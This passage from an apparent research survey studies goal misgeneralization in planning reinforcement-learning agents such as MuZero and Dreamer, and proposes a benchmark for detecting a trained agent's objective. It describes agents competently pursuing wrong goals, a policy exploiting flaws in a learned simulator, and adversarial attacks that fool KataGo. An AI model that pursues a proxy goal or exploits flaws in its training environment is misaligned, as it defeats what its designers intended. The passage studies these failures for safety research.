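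*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) explains how this mismatch preserves errors in the learned values. Suppose the learned value of some state is too high. An agent following a policy that heads for high values would go there, receive little reward and correct the estimate. A planner that looks ahead may predict low rewards along the way and avoid the state, so the agent never collects the data that would correct its value. To prevent this, the paper keeps the policy close to the planner's recorded behavior. In MuZero's search, by contrast, the prior keeps the planner close to the policy.

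*Dream-MPC* illustrates what planning contributes to the training data. It tested value estimates on episodes from BMPC, a successor of TD-MPC that imitates its own planner, in a task where a simulated dog has to run. TD-MPC2 trained without planning gave nearly the same value to every episode, and the values were far too low. Training with the planner partly corrected this, apparently because the planner's random samples led the agent to try actions its policy would have missed.

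In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a robot's model proposed 16 sequences of actions in each of 64 situations, and the researchers ran all 1,024 to the end. Choosing a sequence at random would succeed 50.2% of the time, and choosing a successful one whenever there was one would succeed 59.4% of the time. Choosing by learned value succeeded 51.6% of the time, or 50.3% with ties broken at random. Some sequences succeeded and others failed in only 13 of the 64 situations. In the other 51, all 16 sequences succeeded or all 16 failed, so even a perfect value model could not have changed the outcome.

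### Can an accurate reward model describe the agent?

These results are a problem for using MuZero as a stand-in for a mesa-optimizer. Planning agents are appealing because their objective is in a known place, but a policy prior outputs only action probabilities and contains no separate objective to inspect. The maze agent could have a reward model that correctly predicts a reward for any door and a prior that strongly favors moving toward red objects. With a small search, it might head for them, which a researcher who had checked only its reward model would not have expected.

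However, the high scores without search don't prove that the prior controls the full agent, because when the prior and the search favor the same action, removing either one may leave the choice unchanged. A more informative experiment would reverse the learned rewards and values after training and leave the prior alone. An agent that relied mainly on its prior would behave much as before, while one that relied on its search would start to avoid what it used to seek. Neither He and colleagues nor Hamrick and colleagues changed a trained agent's rewards in this way.

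A defender of MuZero as a test case can reply that the prior comes from search. It is trained to match the search's visit shares, and the search used the learned rewards and values. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the prior "has learned to internalise the benefits of search". Results from Hamrick and colleagues support this. Training with full search instead of one-step lookahead raised the median score of agents that act without search from 46.7 to 90.3. On this view, the reward model explains which actions the prior favors even when the agent no longer uses that model.

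That answer is good for familiar situations but weak for new ones. No search in training produced a target for a maze with blue doors, so the prior's response to blue doors depends on how the policy network generalizes, and the reward model might generalize differently.

The targets also depend partly on the prior. If the search never tries an action, training on the visit shares lowers that action's prior further, however large the reward would have been. Grill and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of using visit shares. MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the start of each training search, which reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee that the search tries every good action.

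*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) uses a prior learned from human games rather than from search, and keeps the search close to that prior so that the program plays both well and like a person. The program's behavior is a compromise between expected reward and human habits, so its reward model would account for only part of that behavior.

A researcher could weaken the influence of MuZero's prior by running more simulations or lowering the exploration constant c. MuZero's choices would then depend more on its learned rewards and values, but the search would also reach more actions for which those estimates are unreliable. In Lunar Lander, removing the prior entirely made the agent follow its predicted rewards more directly, but it could no longer land.

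## Experiments under changed environments

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralization, in which an agent acts incompetently outside its training distribution, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently advances a goal other than the intended one. The Lunar Lander agents without a policy prior failed through incompetence, which is capability misgeneralization. An agent that landed smoothly in the wrong place would have shown goal misgeneralization.

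They warn that a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. In their example, a planner uses a learned world model and a learned reward model. Improving the world model should make the planner more competent, but if the reward model has a systematic bias, the planner will pursue the wrong goal more competently.

The column of cells shows how this could happen. The gate is now open, and the agent in C has a reward model that wrongly predicts 2 for the top exit. If its world model still predicts a closed gate, the agent goes to the bottom exit and receives 1. If more experience then corrects the world model but not the reward model, the agent walks up, as in the introduction, and receives nothing, so its score falls because its world model improved. In the terms of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the agent was suboptimality aligned before the correction.

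The argument holds only if the reward model's errors are consistent. If they varied randomly from state to state, the planner would seek out scattered states whose reward is overestimated, and its behavior would not look like the pursuit of a goal. Ngo and colleagues use PlaNet as an example of an agent that plans toward goals, provided its reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, but they say it is unclear which representations it learned. Their argument therefore describes a possible failure, and experiments are needed to show whether it occurs.

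### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. The agents were feed-forward networks trained with PPO to play simple video games, and had no explicit planner, world model or reward model.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and skilfully made their way to the end of the level. Similarly, agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

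In another maze, which closely resembles the red-door example, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether this was an error depends on whether the designers cared about lines or yellow things, because the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

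In Keys and Chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

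These games would test different parts of a planning agent. In CoinRun, the agent gets the reward when it touches a coin beside a wall, so a reward model could attribute the reward to the coin or the wall. In Keys and Chests, picking up a key gives no immediate reward, and a reward model trained on single steps would have plenty of evidence of this. The mistake would more likely appear in the learned value model. In a level with three keys and six chests, each key lets the agent open one more chest. In a level with six keys and three chests, the fourth key is worth nothing, but a value model trained only on the first kind of level might still value it as if it opened another chest.

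### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

A low score doesn't show whether an agent pursued the wrong goal or merely failed. Langosco and colleagues formalize the difference by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first averages the probability of the path over reward functions R that an agent might be pursuing, and the second averages it over fixed policies d, which need not pursue any goal. Both averages are weighted by prior probabilities η. If the agent earns little reward but the first average is larger than the second, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

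In a test of this definition on a small grid, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a policy was pursuing a goal if it reliably went to where the goal used to be. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) proposes criteria that are easier to apply. The agent must behave well in training but badly in the new setting, without further training. It must also visibly keep its capabilities and score almost optimally on some non-trivial task. The result can be a matter of degree, as one of the paper's examples shows. Agents collect apples, along with shields that protect them from monsters. An agent trained only on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always present, collected fewer shields once the monsters were gone, but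 still more than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

### A critic and a policy with different goals

Like Dreamer, PPO trains an actor with a critic. Langosco and colleagues checked what the CoinRun critic had learned by comparing its output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher for images from the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

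They then changed the end wall so the agent could pass through it. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the agent passed through, so an actor that followed the critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Apparently the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although the reward came from the coin. The researchers point out that an actor could go wrong in this way even if the critic had learned the true value function.

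A planner using this critic to score its options should stop at the wall. The trained actor walks through it because PPO doesn't use the critic to choose actions. Dreamer's actor could diverge from a correct critic in the same way. MuZero's search would weigh a policy prior that favors moving right against a learned value that favors staying at the wall.

### How much variety prevents it

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. Even without these levels, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it, so the coin had some influence. The habit of going to the corner was harder to remove. When the researchers placed the cheese anywhere within a region in the upper right, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to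 the cheese.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) partly explains this by proving that training for the highest average return can leave the wrong goal in place if the situations that would expose it are rare enough. Suppose one CoinRun level in 1,000 has a displaced coin, and the agent misses it every time. Its average reward falls only from 10 to 9.99, so training does little to correct the goal.

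The paper instead proposes minimizing the worst-case expected regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. Missing the displaced coin gives a regret of 10 in that level, however rare the level is, so training has to deal with it. The paper proves that coming close to this minimum rules out goal misgeneralization in the setting it defines. In experiments, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal. The more advanced methods did so less often.

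### The nearest tests on planning agents

No published experiment appears to have moved the goal in this way for a trained Dreamer, MuZero or TD-MPC agent and then traced its behavior to the learned reward or value. Most studies of these agents in changed environments measure only returns. In *VIGOR* (2026), DreamerV3's return fell sharply when the camera position, background or lighting changed a lot. A method for keeping latent states consistent raised its average return under such changes from 635.3 to 767.8 on one set of control tasks, which suggests that faulty latent states caused part of the loss. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) changes the physics rather than the visuals, for example by giving Dreamer a longer or shorter pole to balance. Neither change separates the intended goal from a proxy.

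A more useful series of experiments changes the reward itself. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed an environment with two exits, X and Y. Leaving by X gives a reward of 4, and leaving by Y gives 2. Once the agent has learned this, the reward at X drops to 1. The agent then trains only in a small zone around X, which it can leave only through X. Finally, the researchers start it between the two exits. A good planner would lower its estimate of the reward at X and head for Y, even though it had not been near Y since the change.

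The agents keep learning after the change, so this is a test of adaptation and not of how a finished agent generalizes. It still distinguishes an agent that competently pursues an outdated goal from one that has lost its way. The researchers measure

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) Δ

where fᵢ is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches Y in time and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An ideal planner has a regret of 0. On a version of Mountain Car, MuZero's best setting had a regret of 2,240, the equivalent of failing completely for that many steps. A standard model-free method had 7,300.

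van Seijen and colleagues leave the cause open but suspect predictions that depend on the agent's old policy. In a simple grid, an agent whose model predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1,680. With a model that predicted two steps ahead, the regret was 24,870, because the result of two steps depends on what the agent does in between, and the model had learned this from an agent that was heading for X. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, add another likely cause. MuZero updates its learned value only for states on the paths it has taken, so the news about X may not reach the rest of the environment. Both explanations locate MuZero's failure mainly in its learned value, though neither paper inspected that value directly.

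Wan and colleagues observed both kinds of failure in their own grid experiment. A model-free agent kept going to X and collected the reduced reward of 1. Two model-based agents with faults like those described above mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. The agent with the outdated goal therefore scored higher than the agents that had partly learned of the change.

The researchers also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a robot arm with two targets instead of the exits. Neither adapted when the reward changed, and maps of DreamerV2's predicted reward showed why. If the agent kept all its old data, it overestimated the reward at X. If the researchers cleared the data at the change, the agent predicted the reward at X correctly but was badly wrong elsewhere, because the network had forgotten the rewards there.

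Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) measured these errors in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. With a large store of old data, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at X instead of 1. The true reward at Y was 2, so an agent that predicted Y correctly would still have preferred X, competently pursuing an outdated goal. With a small store, the model predicted X correctly but had forgotten the reward at Y, which left the agent with little to aim for. The reward model was at fault in both cases, but only the first error gave the agent a wrong goal.

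Their remedy deletes old data only from the neighborhood of new data. The agent then discards its outdated experience of X and keeps its experience of Y. With this change, DreamerV2 and PlaNet both came close to the best possible return. This is good evidence that the reward errors caused the failures, but not conclusive, because the remedy also changes which data trains the rest of the world model.

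### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train a planning agent on levels like those in CoinRun, stop all learning, and then move the coin. At each step, the researchers would record the predicted reward, the learned value, the policy prior and the action, and would compare the imagined next states with the real ones. They would also need scenes with a coin but no wall and scenes with a wall but no coin. To measure behavior, they could count how often the agent chooses the coin and how often it chooses the wall. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly measures how often agents pick one object over another in unfamiliar environments that contain two objects.

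These records would show which predictions are wrong, but not which errors cause the agent to fail. To find out, the researchers could replace the learned reward with the environment reward, the learned value with the correct value, and the world model with the real simulator. In a small environment, they can compute the correct values with value iteration. If replacing only the reward model sends the agent to the coin, its errors caused the failure.

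Replacing one part at a time isn't enough when several are wrong. Suppose the reward model predicts 0 for a coin away from the wall, the value model is also wrong, and the researchers replace only the value model. With γ = 0.9, the correct value of standing next to the coin is 10, because the agent could take it on the next move. But the planner assigns 0 to taking the coin, since the predicted reward is 0 and the episode then ends, and 0.9 × 10 = 9 to waiting, so it waits beside the coin forever. Replacing only the reward model would also fail if the coin were too far away for the search to reach. The experiment therefore needs all eight combinations of learned and correct parts, repeated with larger searches to reduce the influence of the policy prior.

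Dreamer needs a different procedure because its actor doesn't use these models when it acts. The researchers would have to train a new actor with each combination, or compare the original actor's choices with those of a planner using the same models.

### World models that meet a new goal

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested planners whose designers supply the goal. The planner simulates 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The planner has no learned reward or value, so failures must come from the world model, the way it represents states, or the search.

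The researchers trained the models on recordings of experts doing one task, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, then tested them on eight new tasks with the same physics. Each position and each action in the new tasks was familiar from the recordings, but the combinations were rare. The table gives success rates for two models that work from images and for a predictor that receives the exact positions of the objects.

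| Task | LeWorldModel (images) | DINO-WM (images) | Predictor with exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block (trained) | 84.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Avoid the block | 27.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Stack-T, which involves contact with the block | 46.0% | 40.7% | 70.7% |
| Insert a peg (trained) | 26.7% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| Extract the peg | 6.0% | 11.3% | 16.7% |

Avoiding the block takes only simple movement, and the predictor with exact positions always succeeded. The image models therefore probably failed this task because of how they represented the unfamiliar scene. All three failed to extract the peg, even the one with exact positions, so perception can't be the whole explanation. When a task involves contact, an action's effect depends on how the objects touch, which makes it harder to predict new combinations from familiar ones.

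Nam and colleagues explain how expert recordings can mislead a world model. If the expert follows a policy π, the recordings show transitions with the probabilities

T_π(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

A model can fit this average without using the action. Suppose the expert moves toward the block 95% of the time when far from it. A model that always predicts movement toward the block will be right 95% of the time there. But when a planner uses the model to evaluate moving away, the model still predicts movement toward the block. To test for this fault, the researchers held the state fixed, varied the action and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. It changed less in places where the expert's goal had restricted the expert's movements. They caution that a small change doesn't necessarily mean the prediction is wrong.

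This is a concrete version of the worry that preferences might leak into a world model. The model's predictions still reflect the old goal even though the planner has a new one. But this doesn't give the planner a reason to pursue the old goal. If all its options seem to lead to the same place, it has no basis for choosing among them and is more likely to act incompetently.

A simple navigation task complicates the classification. When the goal changed, LeWorldModel's prediction error over 25 steps fell by 6%, but its success rate also fell, from 89.3% to 80.7%. The planner measures distance to the goal in the model's latent space, so a distorted latent space can make the wrong end state look closest. The model therefore partly determined how the planner scored progress toward the goal the designers chose.

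### Go programs that misjudge a position

The Go program KataGo, like AlphaZero, searches with the real rules of the game, so its world model and final reward are both exact. Researchers trained attacking programs that beat KataGo most of the time, even though amateurs can defeat these programs. The best-known attack gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker slowly surrounds. KataGo's network rates the group as safe until it is too late to save it. Human players have learned to use the same attack.

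The fault is in the learned value, though a policy prior that rates the saving moves as unlikely may also contribute. As with AlphaZero, mid-game search rarely reaches far enough for the true result to correct the error. More search weakens the attack but does not reliably stop it. Training on games against the attackers helps against the attacks it covers, but researchers have found new ones.

KataGo plays to win, but its estimate of who is winning is wrong. Its strong play elsewhere on the board might suggest goal misgeneralization, but its moves serve no other goal well. Someone who inspected only its learned values would see that lost positions are rated highly and could wrongly conclude that reaching them was its goal.

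### Agents that exploit a learned simulator

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy entirely inside a learned simulator of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The reward was the number of steps the agent survived. The policy learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made their fireballs disappear. It survived for a long time in the simulator but did badly in the real game, where these movements didn't stop the fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the simulator's predictions more random, so that the policy couldn't rely on particular flaws.

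The policy competently pursued survival in the simulator, but its movements did not keep it alive in the real game. This fits Everitt's argument that an agent's actions may bear little relation to its objective once its world model stops making sense.

Some planners go wrong even earlier, when they choose a target. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that generate imagined target states and then try to reach them. Most accepted these targets without checking them, including impossible ones, and often behaved erratically while pursuing them. Training a separate evaluator to reject unreachable targets significantly improved several kinds of planning agents.

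### Reward, value or world model

The table classifies the main cases by the part that failed and by what the agent did as a result.

| Case | Faulty part | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Learned value, and separately the policy | Competently pursued a wrong goal |
| MuZero after a reward change | Probably learned value | Slow to switch to the better exit |
| DreamerV2 with old data kept | Learned reward | Probably pursued the outdated goal |
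| DreamerV2 with old data cleared | Learned reward | Lost track of the better target |
| Planners given a new goal | World model, including its latent states | Mostly incompetent |
| KataGo under attack | Learned value | Competent until it lost the misjudged group |
| Policy trained in a learned simulator | World model | Succeeded in the simulator and failed in the game |

Knowing which part of an agent is faulty isn't enough to predict whether it will be competent. DreamerV2's reward errors could leave it either competent or incompetent. DreamerV3's reward model missed some rewards on its training tasks, which left the agent stuck partway through a task but didn't give it a new goal. A reward or value error creates a wrong goal only if it makes some reachable outcome look consistently better than the intended one. World-model errors more often cause incompetence, because the agent's plans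 don't have the results it predicts.

The boundaries between an agent's parts also depend on its design. In Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator, the prediction that the agent would survive a fireball was a prediction about the world, but it also determined the reward, because the agent earned a reward for every step it survived. An agent with a separate reward model could make the same mistake in either its world model or its reward model. Running the reward model on the real observation, as in the earlier test for world-model errors, would show which model was wrong.

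## Recovering a known reward and building a benchmark from it

Researchers can test a method for finding objectives by hiding a known reward and checking whether the method recovers it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) did this with value iteration networks in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They wanted to infer what people want from their actions, even when people plan badly, so they simulated demonstrators with human-like biases and hid the demonstrators' rewards.

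### Inverting a value iteration network

Each demonstrator moved around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven cells had positive or negative rewards. It could step in four directions or stay put, and any step might slip sideways. One demonstrator planned optimally, and five had a bias:

- The myopic one looked only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident one treated the likeliest result of a move as even likelier than it was.
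- The underconfident one made the opposite mistake.
- The naive one overvalued immediate rewards, like someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but takes the $100 when the day comes. It didn't foresee this, so a small reward could stop it on the way to a large one.
- The sophisticated one had the same weakness but foresaw it, and took a detour around the temptation.

Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose better actions more often but not always.

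The method trains a VIN to imitate a demonstrator's planning and then runs the training backwards. In the first stage, the VIN receives the layout w and rewards r of each grid, and gradient descent adjusts its weights θ until its output f matches the demonstrator's policy π. In the second stage, the weights stay fixed and gradient descent adjusts the rewards instead:

θ = argmin L( f_θ(w, r), π ), with r known

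r = argmin L( f_θ(w, r), π ), with θ fixed

L measures the mismatch between the two sets of action probabilities. Shah and colleagues trained the VIN on 7,000 grids with known rewards and inferred the rewards of 1,000 others. A second version of the method used no known rewards. Its VIN first learned to imitate a simulated optimal planner. Gradient descent then adjusted the VIN's weights and the rewards together to fit 8,000 biased demonstrations.

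For comparison, they inferred rewards with VINs trained to imitate only an optimal or a noisily optimal planner, and with an exact planner that assumed optimal behavior. They then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured what share of the maximum true reward this earned.

| Planner used to infer the reward | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
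| VIN, assumes optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| VIN, assumes noisily optimal | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| VIN, learns the bias, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| VIN, learns the bias, no rewards known | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a bias is small compared with the accuracy lost by using a VIN instead of an exact planner. This holds for the demonstrators without noise, but for the noisy ones the exact planner's wrong assumption did much more harm than the VIN's inaccuracy. For the demonstrator whose only fault was noise, the exact planner recovered just 8.7%.

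### Why behavior cannot separate planner from reward

Shah and colleagues had to assume something about the planner, because Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that one cannot infer a reward from behavior alone. Any reward is compatible with the observed behavior, since the planner might ignore the reward and always produce that behavior. A less artificial example is that an agent that maximizes a reward r acts exactly like one that minimizes −r. More data doesn't help, because both explanations fit all of it.

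Both versions of the method avoid this by assuming that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar grids, along with one further assumption or input. One version is also given some of the rewards. The other assumes the demonstrator is nearly optimal, so it starts from an optimal planner. When Shah and colleagues left out that starting point and adjusted the weights and rewards together from scratch, the inferred rewards led to only 2.6% of the maximum reward.

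Yet the version without a starting point predicted behavior best. After the researchers moved the walls, it matched 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. The exact planner matched only 25.7%, although its inferred reward earned 98.1% of the maximum. Ties between equally good moves make high accuracy difficult, but they don't explain why the order reversed. Errors in the planner and the reward can compensate for each other, so predicting behavior well is poor evidence that a method has found the reward.

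*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) instead assumes that an agent's action probabilities reflect its estimated returns in a known way. In the simplest case, an agent that picks A twice as often as B expects ln 2, or about 0.69, more return from A. The probabilities give only differences in return between actions, so the method needs an extra constraint, such as a known reward for one "anchor" action in every state. The Bellman equation then gives the other rewards. An experimenter who designed the environment can supply such an anchor, but nobody could do so for an agent whose objective is unknown.

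Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. They also prove that, for an agent competent at enough different goals, the policy and the goals determine an approximate world model. Shah and colleagues gave their method the correct layout of each grid. Finding a planning agent's objective from behavior alone is harder, because the agent's world model is also unknown and may be faulty.

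### Using more than the agent's actions

A method with access to the network can use its internal workings and its outputs as well as its choices. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, compared two planners that generate a whole path by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. They trained the base model on exploratory paths through a maze and the expert model on paths to a goal. At each step, the two models change a noisy path x in different directions, s_base and s_expert. A third network, ρ, learns a reward whose slope matches the difference:

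∇ρ(x, t) ≈ s_expert(x, t) − s_base(x, t)

where t is the stage of noise removal. If both models are exact, this determines the reward up to a constant. In the mazes, the method found the correct goals. In three simulated running tasks, steering the base model with the recovered reward significantly improved its performance.

The method needs a suitable base model, and any preference the two models share cancels out. If both avoided a certain corridor, the recovered reward would not reflect that avoidance.

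*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only one model. That model must be built so that its output is the slope of a single function, which means the method cannot be applied to a finished network of a different design. If the expert is optimal in a particular noisy sense, the slope matches that of the expert's Q-function. The result is therefore closer to a learned value than to a single-step reward.

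### Replacing the reward in a trained planner

Even a correctly recovered reward may have little influence on what the agent does. *Represented but Not Used* argues that in language-model agents, a value that researchers can read from the network need not control the choice of action. In a planning agent, the most direct test is to replace only the reward or value model and see whether the behavior changes to match.

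Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, did this with a simulated two-legged walker. Their planner works like PlaNet's, except that it draws its candidate action sequences from a model that imitates recorded behavior and scores them with a learned estimate of return. After training, they replaced the learned estimate with the average, over the predicted states, of

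5 exp( −(h − h*)² / 2σ² )

where h is the walker's height, h* is a target and σ² = 0.0005. The score is 5 at the target height and about 0.4 when the height is off by 0.05. With a target of 0.9 the walker lunged forward with its head down, with 1.2 it balanced, and with 1.4 it jumped repeatedly. None of this was in the recordings.

The component that scores the plans can therefore redirect the agent. But Zhou and colleagues present individual examples rather than success rates, and the experiment doesn't show how closely the original behavior followed the original learned estimate. The proposed actions imitate the recordings, so they alone could have produced much of the original behavior.

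Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, built a Dreamer-style world model whose reward depends only on a few named facts, such as the agent's coordinates. The predicted reward for reaching a goal at (x*, y*) is

Pr(x = x*) × Pr(y = y*)

so changing the goal means changing two numbers. They trained the model with the goal in one room of a small maze, moved the goal to the opposite room, and planned with a tree search that used no learned value or policy prior. They ran similar tests in a 3D maze and in Sokoban. The agent succeeded in 75.6% of episodes without further training, compared with 79.3% for the same search in a perfect simulator, so most failures probably came from the search. Here too the behavior followed the new reward. But people wrote both the old and the new reward functions, so the experiment tests the planner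 and world model, not a reward the agent had learned.

Replacing Dreamer's reward model has no effect until a new actor is trained. Tamassia and colleagues froze DreamerV3's world model, trained a new reward predictor on relabeled recordings, and then trained a new actor. The method failed in all five environments. In two of them, DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task either, so only the other three failures provide much evidence about transfer.

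A likely cause is that the world model learned too little about states that didn't matter for the old task. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) collected data with a Dreamer agent that was learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. They then gave the agent rewards for running backward and for flipping in either direction, and it did about as badly as an agent trained on random exploration. An agent that had first explored without any reward, seeking situations where several predictors disagreed, did well on all the tasks. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* reports a related weakness in MuZero, which handled variation among its training tasks well but transferred less well to unseen rewards.

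If behavior doesn't follow a new reward, the old reward model may still be steering the agent. The experimenter can check this by repeating the test in the real simulator, or by choosing a new reward that depends only on well-explored states. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) does the reverse experiment. It freezes the reward model and updates only the predictions of how the world changes, so any change in the agent's plans must come from those predictions.

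### A benchmark protocol

These experiments suggest a benchmark for detectors, meaning methods that take a trained network and report its objective. It could work as follows:

1. **Choose the reward.** The experimenter picks an environment reward and builds training levels in which several features always accompany it, such as a door, the color red and a position. Other agents train on levels that separate these features, so that some learn the intended objective.
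2. **Train the agent.** All learning then stops.
3. **Record the learned reward and value.** The experimenter does this in levels that separate the features, using real observations.
4. **Hand over the network.** The detector receives the weights and can run the agent, but gets no names for its parts. It has to predict a reward for each move on a list, so that the experimenter can compare its answer with the known functions using a measure that ignores potential shaping.
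5. **Score the answer.** Two simple methods provide a comparison. One always reports the training reward, and the other sees only behavior, like the method of Shah and colleagues.
6. **Replace the reward model.** The experimenter records which choices change, then gives the altered network to the detector. If the detector really reads the reward model, its answer should change to the new reward.
7. **Repeat.** The experimenter varies the rewards, the misleading features and the random starting weights.

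The test should be repeated on many agents because a detector could easily guess one agent's objective by luck. With three equally likely objectives, a random guess has a one-in-three chance of being right for one agent, but random guesses for 20 agents have only about a 1.3% chance of being right for at least 12. Changing the misleading feature from agent to agent also prevents a detector from scoring well by always answering "red".

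### One gridworld with three different answers

Suppose an agent trains in a 5 × 5 room with a red door in the middle of the right edge. Entering the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent has an accurate world model but no policy prior. It scores each possible move by adding the predicted reward to 0.9 times the learned value of the next cell. If the move would end the episode, the score is the predicted reward alone.

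The reward model has learned to predict 1 for entering anything red, while the value model has learned the old door position. The value model predicts 1 for a cell next to that position, 0.9 for one two moves away, 0.81 for three, and so on. It also happens to predict 1 for the door's own cell, for which it has no data because training episodes always ended there.

In the test room, a blue door is in the middle of the left edge and a red ball is in the middle of the top edge. The cell where the door used to be is empty. Entering the door or the ball ends the episode, but only the door gives a reward. The agent starts in the center, two moves from the door, the ball and the empty cell. No single move earns a predicted reward, so the agent chooses by learned value. Moving right scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and moving in any other direction scores 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73. The agent goes right and stays around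 the empty cell.

The agent would head for the ball only from the three cells next to it. In the other 20 free cells, its moves would fit the goal of reaching the old door position. If it searched two moves ahead, it would also head for the ball from the center, because the ball would score 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the old door position 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If it searched six moves ahead, it would head for the ball from every free cell.

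| Reference answer | Search one move deep | Search six moves deep |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | Door | Door |
| Learned reward | Anything red | Anything red |
| Objective that best predicts behavior | Old door position | Anything red |

A detector that answers "red" for the one-move agent correctly identifies the learned reward but is wrong by the other two standards. If the experimenter replaces the reward model with the true reward, the one-move agent's plan changes in only six of the 23 free cells, those next to the ball or the door. From the center, it still moves to the right. If the agent searches two moves deep, its plan changes in 13 cells. The learned reward therefore has some influence, but the learned value controls most of the one-move agent's choices. If the experimenter also replaced the learned value with the correct one, the agent would go to the door from everywhere.

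### Which answer to score

A real reward model has shown a similar gap between the first two standards. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained one on images of a grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. The model fit an expert's runs, but it also predicted 1 when the researchers removed the block. With two goal blocks, it predicted about 0 when the agent reached one of them, and with many blocks it predicted a large negative number. A rule of "1 minus the number of visible goal blocks" would fit these results, so the learned reward would also favor destroying a goal block.

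The environment reward is the weakest of the three standards. A method that ignores the network and repeats the training reward gets a perfect score for every agent that learned properly. Comparisons with the environment reward are still worth reporting, because safety researchers want to discover how the learned reward differs from it.

The learned reward is the best standard for testing whether a detector can read an objective inside a network, because the experimenter can change it and can measure it exactly for any real observation and action. But it is a fair standard only to the extent that the replacement test shows that it steers the agent's behavior. For an agent like the one-move planner, the benchmark should score the learned value separately, since a detector that reported only "red" would miss most of what determines the agent's choices.

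The objective that best predicts an agent's behavior is the most relevant to what it will do next, but also the hardest to define. Shah and colleagues' results show that this objective depends on an assumption about the planner, and it also depends on the agent's beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can miss its goal in a grid while acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. The paper therefore decodes a language model's internal map and judges the model's moves against that map. For a planning agent, the experimenter knows the search procedure and can run the world model, so assumptions about the planner and the agent's beliefs are much easier to justify. The experimenter should fit the objective on some rooms and score it on others, because many objectives can explain the same few paths.

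### Labelled modules and distillation

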